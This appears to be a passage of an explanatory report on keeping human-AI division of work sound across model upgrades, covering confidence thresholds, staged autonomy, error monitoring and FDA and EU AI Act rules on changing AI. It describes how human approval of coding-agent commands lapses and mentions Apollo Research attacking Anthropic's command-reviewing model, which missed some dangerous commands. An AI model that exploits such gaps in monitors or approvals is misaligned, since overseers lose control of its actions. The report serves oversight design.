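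People can also lose track of what the machine is doing. Johnson's report on airliner descents describes a button on the Boeing 747-400 that starts one of several behaviours, depending on the aircraft's position and the altitude that air traffic control has cleared. A pilot who expects one behaviour may get another. At the insurer, a handler might assume that the model is still settling a claim that the system has just returned to her. Each file should show whether the model or a person is handling the claim, and the claim should stay with its current owner until the new one has accepted it.

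Interruptions are another drawback. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. For the insurer, this might mean letting a handler finish a call before the system sends her another claim.

### When the machine's ability changes too

Researchers designed most of these methods for machines whose abilities stay the same while conditions change. For example, the program in Vogl's experiment estimated the aviator's workload, and the steering in the driving experiment never failed. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with automated agents. Most of the studies dealt with roles and coordination, and few looked at how such teams improve over the long term.

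A rule such as "when the queue passes 100, the model settles small claims alone" depends on how often the model gets small claims right, which a new release can change. The insurer therefore has to treat the model's error rate as a variable too, and estimate it separately for each kind of claim and each model version.

One way to estimate it is to learn from people's corrections. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) does this during deployment, while it divides cases between a language model and busy experts. But it assumes that the model stays fixed, and it gets feedback on only some cases. If people see only the claims on which the model has low confidence, nobody discovers its confident mistakes. The insurer would need people to check a random sample of the claims that the model settles alone.

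### A confidence threshold, step by step

The commonest way to divide cases automatically is a confidence threshold. The model gives each answer a confidence score. The firm accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) asks the model to state its confidence as a whole number and judges a threshold by two quantities:

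coverage = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

risk = wrong answers at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

Suppose the insurer wants the model to decide some cover questions without a handler, and accepts a risk of up to 2%. It runs the old model on 1,000 closed claims, records the confidence scores and counts the errors above each possible threshold. It then chooses 80, the lowest threshold that keeps the risk within 2%. In these invented figures, the new model is more accurate overall but also more confident.

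| Threshold | Old model: claims decided alone | Wrong | New model: claims decided alone | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 350 | 2 (0.6%) | 820 | 16 (2.0%) |
| 90 | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 900 | 25 (2.8%) |
| 80 | 800 | 14 (1.8%) | 950 | 36 (3.8%) |
| 70 | 920 | 32 (3.5%) | 980 | 43 (4.4%) |
| None | 1,000 | 70 (7.0%) | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |

If the insurer upgrades and leaves the threshold at 80, wrong decisions that no handler sees rise from 14 to 36, even though the new model makes fewer errors in total. Handlers get 50 claims instead of 200, and a manager could easily mistake that drop for a saving.

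The cause is a difference in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 85% of the answers it scores 85. Among claims scored from 80 to 89, the old model was right on 192 of 200 (96%), so its scores were too low. The new model is right on 39 of 50 (78%), so its scores are slightly too high.

To repair the threshold, the insurer runs the 1,000 claims through the new model and moves the threshold to 95. The model then decides 820 claims alone and gets 16 wrong. Alternatively, the insurer can keep the threshold and first convert the model's stated confidence into the accuracy found in the test, using a formula called a calibration map, which it must refit for each model. Either way, 16 errors in 820 claims are compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%, so a firm with a hard limit of 2% needs a stricter threshold.

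Until the retest is finished, handlers should confirm every decision. Random checks of live work would take much longer to reveal a problem. At 12 checks a day, it would take 30 working days to check 360 of the claims the model decides alone, which would contain about 14 errors instead of the usual six. But the share of claims passed to handlers gives a warning on the first day, before anyone knows which decisions are right. With 250 claims a day, handlers would receive only 12 or 13 instead of the expected 50 or so.

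Some systems adjust the threshold automatically, which can hide this warning. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes its uncertain steps to a larger one. The paper sets the threshold to produce a chosen average number of handovers and suggests updating it continuously during a warm-up run. If the insurer always sent the least confident fifth of claims to people, the threshold would rise after the upgrade, and at most 16 errors would remain among the other 800. That works well in this example, but if the new model's confidence were a poor guide to which claims it gets wrong, handlers would still receive 50 claims a day while more errors got through.

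A single threshold can also hide differences between kinds of case. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a single threshold set across all languages missed its target for the harder ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but people had to review far more cases in some languages than in others. The insurer's new model makes its errors on deadlines, so claims that depend on a deadline may need their own threshold, or may always need to go to a handler. A change of harness can also matter. *UniGuard* (2026) found that a safety filter's uncalibrated confidence scores were not stable across different settings.

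### Autonomy earned and withdrawn in stages

A firm can give the model more independence as it builds up a record, instead of judging every case by its score. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which each team member has a trust rating that rises and falls. The rating combines capability (whether the member can do the task now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits). If the most capable member has a low rating, the task may go to the next most suitable one.

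The researchers tried this in a computer simulation of four agents exploring a maze, and the combined rating did rise and fall. No people took part, and the researchers chose the capability scores themselves, so the simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it improves anyone's work.

At the insurer, a handler might at first confirm every decision the model makes. After 300 claims without a serious error, which would put the true rate of serious errors below about 1%, the model could decide claims under $1,000 alone. One serious error would send it back a stage. The first stage would take little more than a day, because handlers check all 250 claims each day. The next would take 25 working days if it required another 300 claims without a serious error and people checked only 12 a day.

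One model's record is weak evidence of how its successor will perform, so each new model should start at least one stage below its predecessor. Restarting at the bottom stage requires a day or two of full checking, which is a small burden for the insurer but might be a larger one for a firm with fewer cases.

### How much independence people give coding agents

The best data on how much independence people choose to give an AI comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to intervening when something went wrong.

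The longest stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that factors besides the models' ability contributed, including growing trust and more ambitious tasks. The smooth rise also suggests that users don't start again with each new model, as a staged scheme would require them to. However, the data cover only one company's product, and its user base was growing quickly.

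Approving every step gives less control than it seems to. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% in a week of data for Amazon's coding agent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

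Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers on how they handle both. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), the survey covered 203 users, and 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

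To compare human review with auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, and 110 got past both. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and auto mode is very large, even though the testers might have taken more care on their own projects and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

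In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a model reviews Claude's actions, the default for new sessions on several plans. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made a similar feature generally available in October. In GitHub's version, a model approves requests that are clearly safe and sends the others to the user.

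In these products, a second model does the checking, and that model changes too. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. On new attacks, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. A firm that lets a reviewing model decide which actions reach its staff therefore has to test each new version of the reviewer for negative flips as well.

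## Scheduling re-evaluation, and the rules that require it

After the imaginary insurer has switched models, it has to decide when to re-examine its division of work. It could do this on fixed dates, whenever a new model comes out, or when a measurement crosses a limit.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, say every three months | Slow changes that nobody announces, such as handlers reading less closely | Problems that start just after a review, until the next one | Predictable, but many reviews find nothing |
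| A release | Announced changes, including new abilities | Silent updates, new kinds of claim, changes in how people work | Depends on how often the provider releases models |
| An alarm from monitoring | Changes that move the measured number | New abilities, and errors too rare to show up in the sample | Regular checks, plus time spent on false alarms |

If a problem is equally likely to start at any time, a quarterly review that catches it will do so after 6.5 weeks on average. Monitoring is usually faster, but an error count can't show that the model has become able to do a task people still do. Handlers at the insurer estimate losses because the old model was bad at it. A new model might be excellent at it, but the error log would look the same because nobody asks the model for estimates. The insurer therefore has to retest those tasks after a release or on a fixed date, even if no alarm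 goes off.

### A monitoring rule, with its delay and false alarms

Suppose the new model normally gets 5% of cover decisions wrong. A supervisor picks 20 of its decisions at random each day and checks them against the policy, ignoring any corrections by handlers. That makes 100 a week, with five errors on average.

The simplest rule is to investigate after any week with at least 11 errors. If the error rate stays at 5%, such a week happens by chance about once every 87 weeks. If the rate doubles to 10%, 42% of weeks have 11 or more errors, so the insurer notices after 2.4 weeks on average.

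A slightly better rule, which statisticians call a cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one week to the next:

new total = old total + this week's errors − 7, or zero if the result is negative

The insurer investigates when the total reaches 5. The 7 subtracted each week is roughly midway between the five errors it expects and the ten it is worried about. If four weeks bring 6, 9, 8 and 10 errors, the total is 0, 2, 3 and then 6, so the insurer investigates in the fourth week, although no single week had 11 errors.

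| Rule | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to notice a rise to 7% | Average weeks to notice a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in a week | 35 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 11 errors in a week | 87 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 12 errors in a week | 234 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Cumulative sum | 114 | 9 | 2.3 |

The cumulative sum does slightly better than the 11-error limit in every column. With any of these rules, a small rise in the error rate takes weeks to notice unless the insurer checks more claims. Even if the error rate doubled, the model would make about 140 more errors than usual, at 250 claims a day, in the 2.3 weeks before anyone noticed.

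None of these rules would require a re-evaluation if the type of error changed while the rate stayed at 5%, so the supervisor should also record each error's type.

### A breast-screening AI that needed a new threshold

Medicine has the most developed rules for AI that changes after it goes on sale. A well-documented example from medicine also shows that a release of other software can matter as much as a release of the AI.

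Researchers in Scotland ran Mia, a commercial breast-screening AI, on 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1. At its preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on images from this model of mammography machine.

Mia's maker used some of the data to set a higher threshold for the site, which exposed a second problem. Four of the machines had received a software upgrade during those years, and Mia's recall rate jumped at each one after its upgrade. Monthly rates rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% to between 23.8% and 38.6%. Mia itself hadn't changed. The upgrade had probably altered the images in a way that didn't affect radiologists, whose own recall rate stayed about the same.

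The maker then set separate thresholds for images from before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). The researchers tested these on 45,444 examinations, including 303 cancers that the screening service had found.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, new thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
| First radiologist | 5.4% | 261 |

With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 more cancers. Its recall rate was still above the 9% that British screening standards allow.

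Mia processed only stored images, so the jump affected no patients. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, incorrectly describes this as a live deployment in which the clinical team noticed the jump. In live use, a clinic could have noticed the problem within days by counting how many women Mia flagged.

When Google tried its mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the threshold needed recalibrating because the data had shifted, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to an AI that measures lung nodules. The old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the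 follow-up.

### The FDA's change plan

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law of December 2022, the FDA can instead authorise planned changes in advance, as part of its review of the device. The document that describes them is a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same three-part structure as the version the FDA issued in December 2024:

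- **Description of modifications:** each specific change, the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether software or people will carry them out. The maker also states whether every device will get the same update or whether it will differ between hospitals.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the pass marks and any training for users.
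- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will limit the risks.

A plan can cover retraining on the same kind of data to improve accuracy, or accepting images from another make of scanner. It can also cover use in a particular group within the original patient population, once the maker has enough data about that group. The FDA recommends that makers list only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

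The device has to keep its intended use. A significant change that the plan doesn't mention generally needs a new submission, as does a planned change that fails its pass mark or departs from the protocol. Most changes to the plan itself also need one. A maker that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that, under the 2025 guidance, a plan doesn't give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for a maker to replace the model at will.

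*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update, under such a plan, to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity (how often it recognises the disease when it is present) and specificity (how often it rules the disease out when it is absent). It also had to do no worse than the original, within a set margin, in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

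Most makers haven't used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

A plan covers changes the maker intends to make, but a device can also get worse without any change to its model. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline, because such decline isn't a reportable event.

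The insurer could write a similar plan for its own upgrades. Before the next release, it might decide that a new model can replace the current one with only a notice to staff if it makes no more than ten errors on the 200 test claims, and all of them are kinds that handlers already look for. Any other result would require a full review of the division of work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Before selling one, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a later change that the provider hadn't planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that providers can avoid a new assessment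 for changes they defined in advance and included in the technical documentation. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be, so providers have less to go on than makers following the FDA's guidance.

A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought can take on the provider's duties, which may matter to a business that keeps changing the system's model.

After a sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that US and EU regulators have similar requirements for makers of radiology AI who want to update a model without new approval. The makers must describe how they collect data and retrain the model, and set up quality monitoring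 in real use.

The EU has postponed many of these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the main requirements on high-risk systems:

- **December 2, 2027,** for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
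- **August 2, 2028,** for systems built into regulated products

The postponed part of the Act includes the rules on human oversight and the duties of organisations that use AI. The rules on new assessments and providers' monitoring are in other parts, but they probably have little practical effect until the main requirements apply.

These duties may not apply to the imaginary insurer at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling claims for water damage at home.

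### Retesting the model and re-examining the human role

A new version that passes all its tests can still change how work should be divided between people and AI. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a breast-screening AI that scores each examination from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version.

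A Swedish trial used the older version to divide work among radiologists. Two radiologists read each examination with a score of 10, and one read each of the others. If a clinic installed the new version and kept that rule, 58 of the Norwegian cancers would gain a second reader, but 11 would lose one. Among cancers that doctors found between screenings, 23 would gain a second reader and 24 would lose one. Radiologists would also do about 5% more second readings. Somebody therefore has to reconsider the rule, even though the new version is better overall.

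Most requirements for updates concern the model rather than its users. Fibresolve's targets, for example, measured the device's accuracy. The FDA asks makers to inform users about updates and to train them where appropriate, but neither step shows whether doctors still notice the device's errors. Aviation regulators, by contrast, test pilots on the changed aircraft.

The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An update can make an overseer's knowledge out of date, so these duties imply that somebody should check that knowledge again, but the Act sets no test or interval for doing so.

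The Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to monitor whether everyone uses the AI as intended, as well as the AI's accuracy and fit with the workflow. Its sample audit compares how often doctors recognise a collapsed lung before and after the AI goes live. The insurer could do something similar by planting errors for its handlers twice a year and timing how long they spend on each claim.

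### Whether constant checking is worth the cost

One objection is that checking may cost more than it saves and wear out the people who do it. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* describes an opinion paper that lists practical problems hospitals already have with checking: a lack of standard audit definitions, little statistical expertise outside academic centres, and few databases that link an AI's output to what happened to the patient.

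The insurer can estimate whether its weekly sample is worth the money. At $6 a check, 100 checks a week cost about $31,000 a year. If the model's error rate doubles, it makes about 62 extra errors a week. If handlers catch 70% of them, about 19 get through, which costs $3,750 a week at $200 each. With the cumulative sum, the insurer finds the problem about four weeks sooner than it would with quarterly reviews, which saves about $16,000. With these figures, the rate would have to double twice a year for the sampling to pay for itself.

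The result changes if the new errors are of a kind that handlers don't look for. If handlers catch none of them, finding the problem four weeks sooner saves over $50,000, and one such problem a year is enough to justify the sampling. A firm with a tenth of the claims would save only a tenth as much from the same sample. That firm would probably do better to test each release and track measures that cost almost nothing to collect, such as how often handlers change the model's decisions.

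The objection about exhaustion is strongest when a firm monitors many things at once. One cumulative sum gives a false alarm about every two years, but 20 would together give one about every six weeks, and people who keep finding nothing may stop investigating. Small audits can also cause false alarms. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests, as an example of a trigger, a rise in disagreement between AI and radiologists from 3% to 8%. If each audit covered only 100 cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

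The College recommends matching the depth and frequency of audits to the risk, so that monitoring doesn't cancel out the time the AI saves. The insurer could sample cover decisions every week, because mistakes there hurt customers most, and read a few letters once a month. It could also drop a measure that has never led to a change in the work.

Sharing data would cut the cost further. The Scottish researchers suggested a national set of mammograms for setting thresholds, because many clinics have too little data or expertise to set their own. Insurers could also pool closed claims, with names removed, and split the cost of agreeing on the right answers. But a shared set can't replace local monitoring. Mia's maker had trained and tested it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including the manufacturer of the Scottish machines. A national set would have revealed the second problem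 only if it included images from after the upgrade.
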